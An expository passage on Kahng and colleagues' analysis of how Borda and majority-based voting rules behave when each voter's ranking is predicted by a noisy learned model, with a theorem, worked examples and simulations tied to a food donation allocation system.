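Kahng and colleagues use the Mallows model with a separate true ranking for each voter, instead of the usual single ranking for everybody. The system's prediction for each voter is a noisy copy of her ranking. The noise level is φ = (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the system gets a single comparison right, so a small φ means accurate predictions.

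To connect φ with the measured accuracy of a learned model, one has to decide which pairs the accuracy refers to. If the 90% accuracy of the food donation models referred to neighbours in the true ranking, φ would be 1/9, and the model would almost never misorder two recipients 30 places apart, which seems too optimistic. Kahng and colleagues therefore treat the measured accuracy as applying to the top alternative and the one in place d. This gives

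accuracy = d/(1 − φ^d) − (d − 1)/(1 − φ^(d−1)).

With d = 10, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a φ of about 0.71, a much noisier model.

Their theorem for Borda concerns two alternatives whose average scores on the true rankings differ by at least 2s. For any accuracy above one half and any ε > 0, there is a constant T such that, whenever s ≥ T·d·log d, Borda puts the two in the right order on the predicted rankings with probability at least

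1 − ε^n,

where n is the number of voters. The constant doesn't depend on the number of voters or alternatives. The chance of a mistake therefore falls exponentially as voters are added, provided that the gap is wide enough.

The proof relies on large errors being rare. In one predicted ranking, the probability that an alternative rises by s or more places is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), and the same bound applies to falling. Two alternatives can switch order only if the average score of at least one of them moves by s. This requires a total movement of ns places across the n voters, which becomes extremely unlikely as n grows because the errors are independent.

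The gap is necessary even with unlimited voters. Errors can only lower the alternative at the top of a true ranking and raise the one at the bottom, so they don't average out to zero. Suppose there are four alternatives and φ is 0.5. If x is first for 67% of voters and last for 33%, while y is second for everyone, their true Borda scores are 2.01 and 2.00. On the predicted rankings, the expected scores are 1.761 for x and 1.762 for y, which puts y ahead. This can't happen with three alternatives, because the noise shrinks every expected lead by the same factor.

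Rules based on majorities don't have this protection. Pairwise-majority-consistent rules, which include Copeland, Kemeny, Slater, ranked pairs and Schulze, follow the majority order whenever the majorities have no ties or cycles. For any φ strictly between 0 and 1 and at least three alternatives, Kahng and colleagues construct true rankings with large majorities and no cycles for which the predicted majorities give a different order. The probability of this failure approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

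A version with three alternatives shows the cause. Let 60% of voters hold the ranking abc and 40% hold bca, with φ at 0.5.

| Contest | True share | Expected predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 49.5% |
| a against c | 60% | 59.0% |
| b against c | 100% | 66.7% |

Voters in the larger group rank a directly above b, so the model predicts the order of this pair correctly only two thirds of the time. Voters in the smaller group rank b first and a last, and the model gets the pair right 76% of the time. As a result, a loses more votes than it gains from the errors, and its majority disappears. Copeland elects a on the true rankings but b on the predicted ones. Borda elects b on both, by 1.40 to 1.20 on the true rankings and by an expected 1.17 to 1.09 on the predicted ones.

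This doesn't make b the better choice. Someone who thinks the majority favourite should win would object to Borda's result even when it is computed from the true rankings. But even a large majority can rest on pairs whose order is easy to mispredict, whereas a Borda lead reflects how far apart the alternatives are in each ranking.

Since the theorem doesn't give a usable value for T, Kahng and colleagues ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. When the true rankings clustered around a single order, Borda never reversed a pair for φ of 0.3 or less. With noisier predictions it reversed some pairs, mostly alternatives with similar scores, and the error rate fell quickly as the score gap widened. The pattern was similar when the voters came from two camps with opposite orders.

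They chose Borda for the donation system partly for these reasons and partly because it is easy to explain. When the system recommends a recipient, the screen shows the average rank that each group (donors, recipients, volunteers and employees) is predicted to give it. Anyone who knows the four groups' weights can calculate the Borda score from these averages.
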